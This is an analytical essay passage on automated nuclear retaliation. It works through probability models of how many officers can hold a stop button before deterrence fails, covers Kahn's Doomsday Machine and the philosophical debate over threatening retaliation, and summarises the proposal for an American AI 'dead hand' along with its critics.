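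Joshua Rovner doubts that these threats work. Leaders tend to think their adversaries are more united and competent than they are, so they may not believe that the other side is losing control. A government that hints at accidents may also reveal that it lacks the resolve to make a plain threat. Rovner suggests that such threats may neither coerce anyone nor cause much escalation, because leaders have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons for nearly eight decades.

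Janice Gross Stein stresses how hard it is to give up the right amount of control. The side making the threat has to lose enough control to frighten the target, but keep enough to avoid a disaster if the target doesn't yield. If both sides try this at the same time, both may be destroyed. She looked to the war in Ukraine for evidence but concluded that it was not a fair test, because Russia had by then made only veiled verbal threats and had not put its strategic nuclear forces on alert.

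Pauly and McDermott agreed with Rovner in principle but replied that the overall effect of psychology on coercion was still unclear. They also admitted they were puzzled about why anyone would give in to a leader who seemed out of control, since he might attack anyway.

Rovner's history shows that leaders can be very careful with nuclear weapons when they have to order their use. It is weaker evidence about a force that fires unless somebody intervenes. Even when people can stop the force, some risk of an unwanted war remains, because they may act too late, be misinformed or furious, or trust the machine too much. A cautious B would take that risk into account. But if B's leaders make the usual mistake of assuming that A has everything under control, A will run the risk without getting any deterrence from it.

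## How likely must retaliation be, and how much does each holder take away?

To be deterred, B only has to think A is likely enough to retaliate that attacking is a bad bet. Schelling worked out how likely that is in *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. His arithmetic also gives a rough idea of how many people in A could have the power to halt its automated forces while B is still deterred.

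### The smallest threat that works

Put B's gain from an unpunished attack at 1 and its result from not attacking at 0. If A punishes the attack, B loses X. Suppose A will respond with probability *p*. By attacking, B then expects

(1 − *p*) − *p*X.

B does better to hold back when this is below zero, which means that

*p* > 1 / (1 + X).

If B would lose nine times as much from punishment as it hoped to gain, X is 9, and any probability of retaliation above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. In the earlier game between A and B, X is about 3.3, so the probability that A responds would have to be above 23 per cent, which is why a one-in-ten chance was not enough.

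A fractional threat is a threat to respond with some probability below one. A seems at first to have no reason to make one. Schelling points out that a threat has to be carried out only if it fails, unlike a promise, which has to be kept if it succeeds. So if A threatens far more than it needs to and B stays at home, the excess does A no harm.

But threats sometimes fail, perhaps because A misjudged what B wants or B did not understand the threat. Suppose A gets 1 if B holds back, 0 if B attacks and A does not respond, and −Y if A's force fires. Let Y be 99 and X be 9, with a 5 per cent chance that B will attack whatever A threatens. If A is certain to respond, its expected result is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so it would do better to make no threat. If A responds with a probability just above 10 per cent, its expected result is about 0.45. The smaller threat deters B just as often, and A expects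 to lose much less when B attacks anyway.

Schelling also considered threats that go off by mistake. A watchdog that bites trespassers may bite a passer-by as well. Let *m* be the chance that A's force fires although B has done nothing, counted over the whole time that A means the threat to last. If the threat otherwise works, A expects (1 − *m*) − *m*Y, so the threat is worth making only if

*m* < 1 / (1 + Y).

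With Y at 99, A can accept a chance of firing by mistake of no more than 1 per cent.

The two conditions conflict if making a genuine response more likely also makes a mistaken one more likely. Schelling assumed that the risk of a mistake is a fixed fraction, *a*, of the probability of a genuine response. A can then find a probability high enough to deter B and low enough to be safe only if *a* is less than (1 + X) / (1 + Y). With X at 9 and Y at 99, *a* has to be below 0.1. A halt can help A by reducing *a*.

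### What each holder takes away

The following illustration applies these formulas to people with a stop button, which Schelling did not do, and all its figures are hypothetical. Suppose A's force begins its response automatically and any one of N holders can stop it. Each holder has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a genuine response, regardless of what the others do. The response goes ahead only if no holder stops it, so its probability is 0.8 to the power N. That probability is 80 per cent with one holder and about 33 per cent with five.

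With X at 9, ten holders leave a 10.7 per cent chance of a response, which is just enough to deter B. With eleven, the chance falls to 8.6 per cent and B attacks, so a force that any one of twelve officers could stop would not deter B. With X at 99, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough to deter B, and A could have as many as twenty holders.

| B's loss if punished (X) | Probability needed | Most holders, if each stops 20% of genuine responses | Most holders, if each stops 5% |
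|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 25% | 6 | 27 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 | 44 |
| 99 | 1% | 20 | 89 |

Threatening a worse punishment is a poor way to allow for more holders. Raising X from 9 to 99 makes the punishment eleven times as bad but only doubles the number of holders A can have. A gains much more by choosing steadier people. If each holder would stop one genuine response in twenty instead of one in five, A could have 44 holders instead of ten.

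No real government would lose its fear the moment an eleventh officer received a password. B can only guess at the officers' nerve, and A can only guess at X. Schelling noticed a similar problem with his own model, which in effect divided burglars into those who steal for money and those who steal for fun. A modest risk of prison deters everyone who steals for money, but no risk, however high, deters those who steal for fun. If burglars vary more gradually, every increase in the risk deters a few more of them.

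Suppose A thinks X is equally likely to be 3, 9 or 99, and each holder has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the response. With up to six holders, A would still deter B in all three cases. With seven to ten, it would fail if X is 3, and with eleven to twenty, it would succeed only if X is 99. A therefore starts to lose deterrence at the seventh holder and loses all of it at the twenty-first.

### Twelve switches, one mind

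The assumption so far is that these officers decide independently. If they all make the same decision, perhaps because they follow the same commander, the probability of a response stays at 80 per cent whether A has one switch holder or twelve.

B probably won't know whether the twelve officers will act as one or each decide alone, and that helps A a great deal. If B thinks these are equally likely, the probability of a response is about 43 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the officers were certain to decide separately. Even a 5 per cent chance that they will all act together raises it above the 10 per cent that A needs when X is 9.

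Officers in one chain of command share training and probably information, so treating them as independent overstates how much they weaken the threat. Assuming independence would be more accurate for a group that included, say, a minister, an allied government and the company that wrote the software.

A could also require several holders to agree before a response is stopped. If ten holders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to stop a genuine response, and any one of them can stop it, the response goes ahead 11 per cent of the time. This rises to 38 per cent if two must agree, 68 per cent if three must, and almost 100 per cent if all ten must.

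### Telling a false alarm from an attack

Now suppose that A's sensors have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm while the threat lasts, and that Y is 99. Without a halt, A's chance of firing by mistake is ten times the most it can accept. A's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9, so it should not make the threat.

Adding holders who can't tell real attacks from false alarms does not solve the problem. If each holder stops one response in five at random, A needs eleven holders to bring the chance of firing by mistake below 1 per cent, but with that many, A can't deter B when X is 9. No number of holders works, because each one reduces the chance of a mistaken response and the chance of a genuine one in the same proportion, so Schelling's *a* stays at 0.1.

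The result changes if holders can partly tell genuine responses from false ones. Suppose each stops 5 per cent of genuine responses and 50 per cent of false ones. With four such holders, 81 per cent of genuine responses go ahead but only 6 per cent of false ones do. The chance of firing by mistake drops from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A's expected value rises from −9 to roughly 0.4, so the threat is worth making only with the halt.

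Three of these holders would be too few, because the chance of firing by mistake would still be 1.25 per cent. With X at 9, A could add holders up to 44 before B would find it worthwhile to attack, although each new holder would make the response less likely.

Requiring more than one holder to agree before the force can be stopped gives mixed results. If two of the four holders must agree, 99 per cent of genuine responses go ahead, but so do 31 per cent of false ones, which is too dangerous. A larger group can do better. Suppose there are ten nervous holders, each of whom wants to stop 20 per cent of genuine responses and 50 per cent of false ones. If any one of them can stop the force, 11 per cent of genuine responses and 0.1 per cent of false ones go ahead. If three must agree to stop it, 68 per cent of genuine responses and 5.5 per cent of false ones go ahead. This makes a genuine response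 about six times as likely, while the overall chance of firing by mistake stays below 1 per cent. But three people would have to agree within a few minutes, which is difficult.

### Where the figures could go wrong

The calculation assumes that B would certainly attack if A made no threat. This is probably the assumption that matters most, and most governments are not waiting for a chance to attack their neighbours. If the probability of an attack were only one in ten, the threat would prevent much less, and the highest chance of a mistake that A could accept would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A would then need more than four holders. Seven would be enough, and would let about 70 per cent of genuine responses go ahead.

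Nobody can check such a figure directly. The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, imagined putting a "No Elephants" sign on his front door. If no elephants come in, the sign may have deterred them, or there may have been none nearby.

The holders' rates of 5 and 50 per cent are also unlikely to stay fixed, because a sensible officer will consider how common false alarms are. If B attacks about once in a hundred years and the sensors raise a false alarm about once in ten, ten alarms in eleven are false. The officer then has a good reason to stop anything that looks doubtful. That reason gets stronger as deterrence works better, because real attacks become rarer, and B could work this out too.

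People's trust in the machine will also change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects new military technology to go through a cycle. At first people overestimate it and stop looking for its errors, which psychologists call automation bias. Later the technology may improve faster than its reputation, and people trust it too little.

The four-holder arrangement could fail if officers are either too trusting or too suspicious. If trusting officers each stop only 1 per cent of genuine responses and 10 per cent of false ones, two-thirds of false responses go ahead, and A's threat is again too dangerous to make. If suspicious officers each stop 40 per cent of genuine responses and 60 per cent of false ones, only 13 per cent of genuine responses go ahead. That is still enough to deter B when X is 9, but not when X is 3.

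A could try to measure these rates in exercises, but an exercise can't show how people would behave if they believed the missiles were real. Similarly, Horowitz points out that designers of the warning software would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real nuclear ones. Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that an officer can recognise a false alarm, but one case is very little evidence of how often officers would.

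B may also interfere with the warnings. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or deceive warning algorithms. If B made a real attack look like a fault, the four officers might each stop the response half the time, as they do with false alarms. The probability of a response would then fall from 81 per cent to 6 per cent, and B could attack even with X at 9. But a real attack might kill some of the officers or cut them off, leaving fewer people able to stop the response. B would have to deceive the officers while keeping them alive and connected, which would be difficult to plan.

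### Enemies and allies

The probability of retaliation needed to deter B depends on what B would gain and lose. How likely the holders are to stop the response depends on whether A is defending itself or an ally. If B attacked A's capital, each of the twelve officers might be only 1 per cent likely to stop the force, and 89 per cent of responses would go ahead. If B attacked an ally and each officer were 20 per cent likely to stop the force, only 7 per cent of responses would go ahead.

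Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, is famous for saying that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Soviets but 95 per cent to reassure the allies. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) repeats the remark to challenge it. Healey was explaining a "Healey theorem" of deterrence by 1986, according to the archive record in Digital Commonwealth's *Interview with Denis Healey, 1986* (1986), but the record does not include the two percentages.

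A 5 per cent threshold corresponds to an X of 19. If each holder had a 20 per cent chance of stopping the response, A could have up to thirteen holders and still deter Healey's Soviets, but even one would worry the allies. If each holder's chance were only 1 per cent, the allies would begin to worry once A had more than five holders. Healey's numbers are a politician's rule of thumb, and nobody has measured either of them. But if they are even roughly right, a widely held halt will bring a government that protects others more complaints from its allies than attacks from its enemies.

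One holder can be enough to weaken deterrence. The strategist Lawrence Freedman describes how President Trump shook European confidence in the United States, partly because he had considered leaving NATO during his first term. In February 2025 Trump said he supported the alliance's promise of mutual defence but didn't think there would be "any reason for it". European governments worried about what he would do in a real emergency, and the number of other officials involved did not reassure them.

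Healey's own answer was to escalate in steps. In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that his American counterpart, Robert McNamara, would have liked to defend Europe without nuclear weapons, while the Germans wanted to keep the threat of massive retaliation. Healey's compromise was for NATO to fight with conventional weapons until the enemy was about to overrun it, and then to introduce nuclear weapons in stages, giving the Russians a chance to stop at each one.

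This gives the enemy a chance to stop without giving one to every officer on NATO's side. It probably also makes those officers less likely to interfere, since someone who would refuse to start an all-out nuclear war might still allow a limited first step. In the model, a smaller response lowers X and so raises the probability of retaliation that A needs. But it may reduce each holder's chance of stopping the response by enough to more than offset that increase.

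### Punishing an attack or defeating it

The examples so far involve deterrence by punishment, in which A threatens to hurt B so badly that attacking won't be worth it. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, contrasts this with deterrence by denial, or convincing an adversary that he will not achieve his objective. An automated blockade that would sink an invasion fleet is deterrence by denial.

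Denial usually needs a higher probability than retaliation, because a failed invader may lose little more than the forces it sent. If B would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, X is 1 and the blockade has to work more than half the time. If each holder has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the blockade, A can have at most three holders.

But those holders would have much less reason to stop it, because sinking an invasion fleet protects A's territory, while destroying B's cities after an attack protects nobody. If each holder had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the blockade, A could have thirteen holders. A mistake would also do less damage. If Y were 9, A could accept up to a 10 per cent chance of firing by mistake, so it would need fewer people to catch false alarms.

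Similar reasoning applies to nuclear and conventional punishment. A nuclear response may have an X of 99, which lets A have 20 holders if each would stop it one time in five. A conventional response with an X of 3 needs a probability of retaliation of more than 25 per cent, but A could have 27 holders if each would stop it only one time in twenty. A can therefore have more holders with a weaker weapon than with a stronger one, provided that they are much less likely to stop its use.

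Some governments may not trade probability against damage as the formula assumes. C. Anthony Pfaff, introducing a publication by Echevarria (2025), suggests that autocratic governments can bear greater losses than democratic ones and pay more attention to the risk of failure. If B is such a government, A can't make up for an unreliable response by threatening a more damaging one. A denial force with many independent holders would then be a particularly bad choice, because B's attack would succeed whenever any one holder stopped the force.

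### Do cheap machines make better threats?

Drones and other uncrewed weapons change the holders' reasons for stopping, because they reduce what a government loses by using force. Zegart doubts that costly signals, such as Fearon's sunk costs, are always the most convincing. She argues that a government using drones loses little in lives, money or political support. A government that sends ground troops shows that it is willing to start a fight, but its public may soon tire of the losses. A government that can send drones "all day long" without risking its own people can plausibly continue.

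In the model, this mainly affects whether the holders use the halt. In the two-stage game, A's officers stopped the retaliation because continuing it would have lowered A's payoff by another 6. If drones could punish B at almost no loss to A, and B could do little in return, even a mild concern for A's reputation would keep the officers from stopping them. The officers would still be able to halt the drones, but B would expect them not to.

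Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending American war colleges between 2015 and 2017. She concluded that expensive threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, according to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. The officers knew far more about war than the students in many experiments, but they were giving opinions, not deciding whether to defy a real threat. Zegart limited her claim to states with armed drones confronting states without them.

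*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) explains why that limit matters. In its account, a state is willing to fight if the value of the prize, multiplied by the state's chance of winning, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so fighting brings it 6 on average. If drones cut the cost of fighting from 8 to 2, the state becomes willing to fight. But if the enemy can also do 50 worth of damage to its cities, drones only cut the total cost from 58 to 52, and the state still prefers peace.

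A strong state can therefore make a believable threat against a weak one by moving some cheap machines to the border. Sterbenz and Trager think threats between states that can devastate each other will still require an expensive signal, such as a tripwire force like the American garrison in West Berlin. A faces this second situation because B can strike it again with its remaining weapons. Buying drones will not make A's officers much more willing to risk B's reply.

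Machines are a poor substitute for a garrison, because if B destroys a line of A's drones, A loses some equipment and its voters may not care very much. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that suggested crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also suggested that allies might not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment to defend them. The players also signalled by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This was one exploratory game, so it is better evidence of what players might think of doing than of what would work.

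The political scientists Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto judged armed drones to be "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism", in an article that Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes. They argued that drones can do terrorists serious harm but make it harder to send clear threats and to promise restraint. Terrorist groups can do much less damage in return than a major power can, so they ought to be easier to coerce with threats that can be carried out with little loss. Terrorists may respond differently from governments, so this does not refute Zegart's argument about states, but it does suggest that being able to hurt an opponent for a long time with little loss is not enough to coerce them.

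Cheap forces may still make a major power's commitments more credible. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation that models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, recommends that the United States make mobilisation cheaper for this reason. Moving cheap forces may reveal little about a government's resolve, as Sterbenz and Trager say, but their low cost makes it easier for the government to send them. The dissertation also warns that autonomous weapons could make war more likely, partly because they may lower its economic cost and improve an attacker's prospects.

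### When the holders run out of time

Speed could make the number of holders almost irrelevant. Horowitz's earlier work on autonomous weapons, *When Speed Kills*, focused on faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In remarks included in NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that a force that fights at machine speed may win sooner but may also lose sooner.

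Suppose each of the four holders who can partly recognise false alarms has only a one-in-five chance of acting before the force fires. Each then stops 1 per cent of genuine responses and 10 per cent of false ones, the same rates as for the overtrusting officers. B still has little chance of escaping retaliation, since 96 per cent of genuine responses go ahead. The holders also give A little protection against firing by mistake, because its chance of doing so is back up to 6.6 per cent. An observer who only counted the switches would therefore think A's system was much more cautious than it is.

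Horowitz fears that governments expecting to lose quickly will launch as soon as they receive a warning, or will give commanders advance permission to fire. Giving more commanders this permission is the opposite of adding holders, because any one of those commanders might start a war.

He also gives reasons why this may not happen. Armed forces want weapons that work and they can control, so they have good reason not to hand over the whole decision. Better software might also detect a launch sooner and give people more time to think. In the illustration, a few extra minutes could help A more than several extra officers.

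Horowitz thinks that the more confident a government is that its weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A government with well-hidden submarines can give its officers time to check an alarm. One that expects to lose its missiles within minutes has the strongest reason to automate its response, and its officers would have the least time to stop it.

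## What is the case for a machine that nobody can stop?

If A's officers would have only a minute or two to catch a false alarm, A might remove their stop buttons to gain at least some deterrence. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took this reasoning to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which described a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Air Force Magazine reprinted part of his description in 2014 under the title *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

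Kahn imagined burying the device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connecting it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would trigger the device, which would destroy the Earth. Kahn supposed all this might cost $10 billion.

Kahn didn't want anyone to build his machine. According to the magazine's introduction, most strategists in 1960 thought any nuclear war would be total, automatic and unstoppable. Kahn thought this was absurd, and he imagined a machine that would make it true so that people could see what they were accepting.

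### Kahn's six tests

Herman Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy.

The Doomsday Machine is as frightening as any threat could be. It is also inexorable, because nobody can prevent the response once the bombs have exploded. It should be persuasive, since an enemy who knows the rule does not have to guess how an American president would feel after an attack, though he must still believe that the machine exists and works. Its $10 billion cost was about a fifth of what Schelling said the United States spent on defence each year.

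Kahn's machine would prevent some accidents but not others. Kahn mentioned coding errors as an important technical problem, and nobody could correct one after it had triggered the device. But the machine was designed to wait for actual explosions, so the false alarm of a missile launch that Petrov dismissed in 1983 would not have set it off. Requiring five explosions also allows for a single bomb going off by accident, although an enemy could explode four without triggering the machine.

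The machine completely fails the test of control. Kahn objected that it left no chance of "human intervention, control, and final decision".

### Two variants

The Doomsday Machine would deter only a direct attack on the United States. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), a RAND paper, Kahn also discussed deterring very provocative acts against others and lesser aggression. For these he imagined a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, with a computer that was "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, and if the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world.

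The computer would have to judge, for example, whether a troop movement near Berlin is a threat or an exercise. That is much harder than counting explosions, which sensors can measure, because people can disagree about it in good faith.

Kahn also foresaw a political problem. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and each side's code would probably begin by forbidding the other to build a Doomsday Machine. Completing the second machine would then violate the first machine's code.

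His other variant, the Homicide Pact Machine, would kill only the two enemies. If one attacked, each would automatically destroy the other. Kahn thought this had many of the same drawbacks, though less extreme. Its main advantage was that nobody would be killed by his own equipment. Kahn remarked that intellectuals might not care about the difference, but that practical men preferred to be killed by the other side. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

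### The argument for having no stop

A machine that nobody can stop would remove a weakness in deterrence, which is that a president might decide not to retaliate. Kahn predicted, in a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, that once a president's anger had faded, revenge might make less sense to him than trying to make the best of a bad situation.

An attacker could try to hasten that moment. B might leave most of A's cities standing and threaten to destroy them if A retaliated. It might also offer a ceasefire, pretend that somebody else had launched the attack, or bribe an officer. None of this helps B if nobody in A can stop the retaliation, because B has no decision left to influence.

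B also could not escape retaliation by killing A's leaders, because Kahn's computer would need no order from anyone. A government that has to order its own retaliation gives an attacker a reason to strike the capital first.

The machine might even make A less hasty. Kahn warned that forces that look "trigger-happy" strain the enemy, who may attack if he thinks he is about to be attacked. A government whose weapons would survive an attack can wait. If B could not destroy the buried machine, A would have no need to fire first, and B would know this.

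Another argument is that the machine would make retaliation rarer. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, discusses a "retaliation machine" that launches missiles at the attacker's homeland instead of destroying the world. He points out that it lowers the risk of retaliation by making an attack less likely, but raises it by removing the option to change one's mind after an attack.

Removing officers' power to halt retaliation could make retaliation less likely if it deterred enough attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B has a 2 per cent chance of attacking over some period and that A's officers would let half of all retaliations go ahead. The chance that A retaliates is then 1 per cent. If removing the officers' power cut the chance of an attack to 0.5 per cent, the chance of retaliation would also fall to 0.5 per cent, even though A would respond to every attack. If the chance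 of an attack fell only to 1.5 per cent, the chance of retaliation would rise to 1.5 per cent.

In this example, the machine has to prevent at least half of the attacks that would otherwise happen. That is hard if B already expects A to retaliate half the time, because a much smaller chance can be enough to deter it. Most of the remaining attacks would come from misunderstandings or from leaders who did not weigh the consequences, and a more certain response would prevent few of those. The machine is much more useful if B is almost sure that A's officers would not retaliate.

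### Why Kahn rejected it

Kahn granted that the Doomsday Machine maximised the probability that deterrence would work. He rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically".

Suppose, again using invented odds, that ordinary deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing over some period, and that the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 1 million. The Doomsday Machine would have killed everyone on Earth, or about 3 billion people in 1960, so deterrence would have to fail thirty times less often to keep the expected number of deaths the same. Even if the machine prevented every attack, a one-in-3,000 chance of a fault setting it off would bring the expected number of deaths back to 1 million.

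Kahn reported that most people would accept some weakness to avoid accidents. Wohlstetter cites a choice in which most people preferred a system that was secure against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over an invulnerable one with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war. Kahn himself wanted nuclear powers to accept "substantial degradations of capability" if this made accidents less likely.

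He also thought many people would see building a Doomsday Machine as the most provocative act short of an attack, and some would see it as worse than an attack, because the machine might kill so many people. B would have a further reason to object, because it could not safely attack once the machine was running. If B ever meant to attack, it would have to do so before A finished building the machine.

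Kahn wrote that even if decision-makers could reliably control the machine, it was "still not controllable enough". He thought that neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world, and that the Soviet Union might not either. Those individuals could still only choose between doing nothing and killing everyone. Control in Kahn's sense therefore includes a government's ability to choose how much harm to do, as well as its ability to stop the weapon.

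For this reason his verdict does not automatically apply to A's force. Much of what he found appalling was the size of the punishment, and an automated force that sank six ships would be far less dangerous, even if nobody could stop it, than a Doomsday Machine that could be stopped. His other objections apply to smaller forces too. Nobody could correct a mistake, and two automated forces with incompatible rules could start a war neither government wanted.

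Kahn had once been afraid to discuss the machine in case "some colonel" issued a formal requirement for one, but he was surprised to find that everyone rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. The United States and the Soviet Union also had too much to lose. He was less confident about countries that might become rich and technically skilled but remain desperate or ambitious enough to "gamble all".

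### What goes wrong in *Dr. Strangelove*

The director Stanley Kubrick discussed the machine with Kahn and borrowed it for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with Kahn at RAND, recalls the plot in a book excerpt published by WTTW. The Soviet leader has installed a Doomsday Machine but has not yet told the world. An American commander sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission, and a single nuclear explosion sets off the machine.

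Keeping the machine secret is the obvious mistake, since nobody can fear a machine he has not heard of. But announcing it might not have saved anyone, because the American president did not want a war and the commander might have gone ahead anyway. A threat works by changing someone's decision, while the machine responds to an explosion no matter who caused it or why. When the bomb falls, both governments want to avoid a war, but neither can stop the machine.

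The film shows that a perfectly reliable machine can still destroy the world. It can't show how likely this is, and Kahn's requirement of five explosions would have prevented this particular disaster.

### Can it be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Kavka (1978) considers a country that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

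Kavka argued that it would be right for the country to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He thought the principle overlooked the effects an intention can have even if nobody ever acts on it, such as deterring the enemy from attacking.

But a good leader may not be able to form such an intention. If she is rational and moral, she knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so she can't intend to do it. Kavka concluded that she might have a duty to corrupt herself, for example through re-education that would make her value revenge above innocent lives.

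Kavka noted that strategists had considered handing the punishment over to somebody who badly wanted to inflict it, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. He added a third option, the leader's own future self, whom she might have to corrupt if she had nobody else to rely on. If she can build a machine, she can make the threat credible without becoming a worse person.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails, even though retaliating then makes things worse by the retaliator's own standards. If Gauthier is right, A does not need an irrevocable machine, because its officers could be rational and still let the retaliation go ahead.

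In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, a later book, Kavka replies to several arguments for this view. One is that rational people judge their plans as a whole instead of reconsidering every step. Kavka agrees that this is often sensible, but says it is not when a great deal is at stake and the plan has just failed. Another is that people who are willing to retaliate do better on average, because others leave them alone. Kavka answers that if an eccentric billionaire gave fortunes to everyone with some irrational trait, it might be rational to try to acquire the trait, but the trait would still be irrational.

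Kavka also imagines that somebody will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day. By the afternoon you already have the money, so he thinks drinking it would be irrational, even though you had an excellent reason to intend to.

Gauthier would drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argues that carrying out a commitment can be rational if it leaves you better off than if you had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin meets this condition because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

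But threats usually fail this test. In the game between A and B, if A threatens to retaliate and B attacks anyway, retaliating leaves A with −10. Without the threat, B would still have attacked, but A would have had −4. Gauthier accepted that if his new account was correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), had already sided with Kavka. He saw no inconsistency in approving of the intention to retaliate and condemning the retaliation, because forming an intention and acting on it later are different acts.

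Kavka and Lewis seem to have the better argument. After an attack, an officer can't recover anything by retaliating as planned. B can work this out, which is why A might want a machine that nobody can stop. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculations made sense only if the retaliator had committed itself firmly enough to make the response certain.

### Who is responsible for what the machine does?

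A machine has no intentions, good or evil. Kavka argues that the person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack and, at most, to risk starting a process that may end in retaliation. Whether this is wrong depends mainly on whether the risk is justified.

The philosopher Douglas Lackey used the machine to argue the opposite. He reasoned that if it would be wrong to retaliate after an attack, it must be wrong to build a device that will force you to retaliate, provided there is a real chance of an attack. Dworkin objects that this assumes what Lackey was trying to prove. Kavka already accepts some risk of a wrongful retaliation, so to be consistent he should also accept a machine that fixes the risk at that level.

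Dworkin still thinks it is wrong to threaten civilians, with or without a machine. He compares two imaginary shields that can each deflect half of the enemy's missiles. One sends them to targets its owner has chosen, such as enemy cities. The other can only return them to their launch sites, although some civilians live nearby. He notes that, on traditional views of self-defence, you may throw a grenade back at the person who threw it into your house, but it is doubtful whether you may throw it into his neighbour's house.

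Kavka agrees that the two owners have different values but thinks both may be acting permissibly. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, he says, you may throw it out of the window even though it might injure passersby. His comparison suits a country that has no other way to save itself, but it is less convincing for one that could aim at military targets and still deter the enemy.

People are still responsible for choosing an automated force's targets, but they have to choose earlier. The designers must settle the response before they know who will attack, what will survive or whether the attack will be deliberate. A way to halt the force lets somebody reconsider with more information. It also brings back Kavka's problem, because an officer who could stop a wrongful retaliation but lets it continue shares the blame.

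Lewis doubted that the problem arises in a real nuclear war. He argued that after a large attack, a commander could not know whether retaliation would be useless. Retaliation might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or help to stop the war, but surrender might also be the best way to save what was left. An enemy could not count on the commander to hold back. Lewis thought that intending to retaliate only when it was right would provide "deterrence galore".

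If so, A has little reason to build an unstoppable machine to deter a large attack. Its officers' uncertainty already makes attacking dangerous for B, and the officers can use whatever they learn to choose a better response. Lewis's argument is weaker when the attack is small and clearly over.

### An American "dead hand"

A more recent proposal responds to the speed of modern weapons. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write that Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States in the 1950s. Land-based missiles later reduced this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They fear that a president would not have time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order.

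They first consider three other solutions. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place weapons close to its enemies, so that they would have just as little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Each has serious drawbacks. The first, for instance, would mean radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and accepting that many Americans would die before the country responded.

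The fourth option is an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the AI would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin say this would go well beyond Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership could no longer command its forces, because the AI would assess the attack and choose the response.

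They were not certain that it would work. An AI can't learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program learns the board game Go by playing it over and over. They conceded that AI had failed in numerous ways and that every option was risky. They wrote that their main concern was to make Americans face the shortage of time, whichever solution they chose.

They also expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon published one, *Strangelove redux*, in which Field (2019) summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

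O'Brien (2019) disputed the claim that new weapons had changed so much in *Whither Skynet?*. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower on a long flight, so it gives leaders more time to move or respond. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo might reach a port, but not the military headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast had already been able to threaten Washington for decades. O'Brien did not discuss the hypersonic cruise missiles behind the six-minute estimate, so he left part of the problem unanswered.

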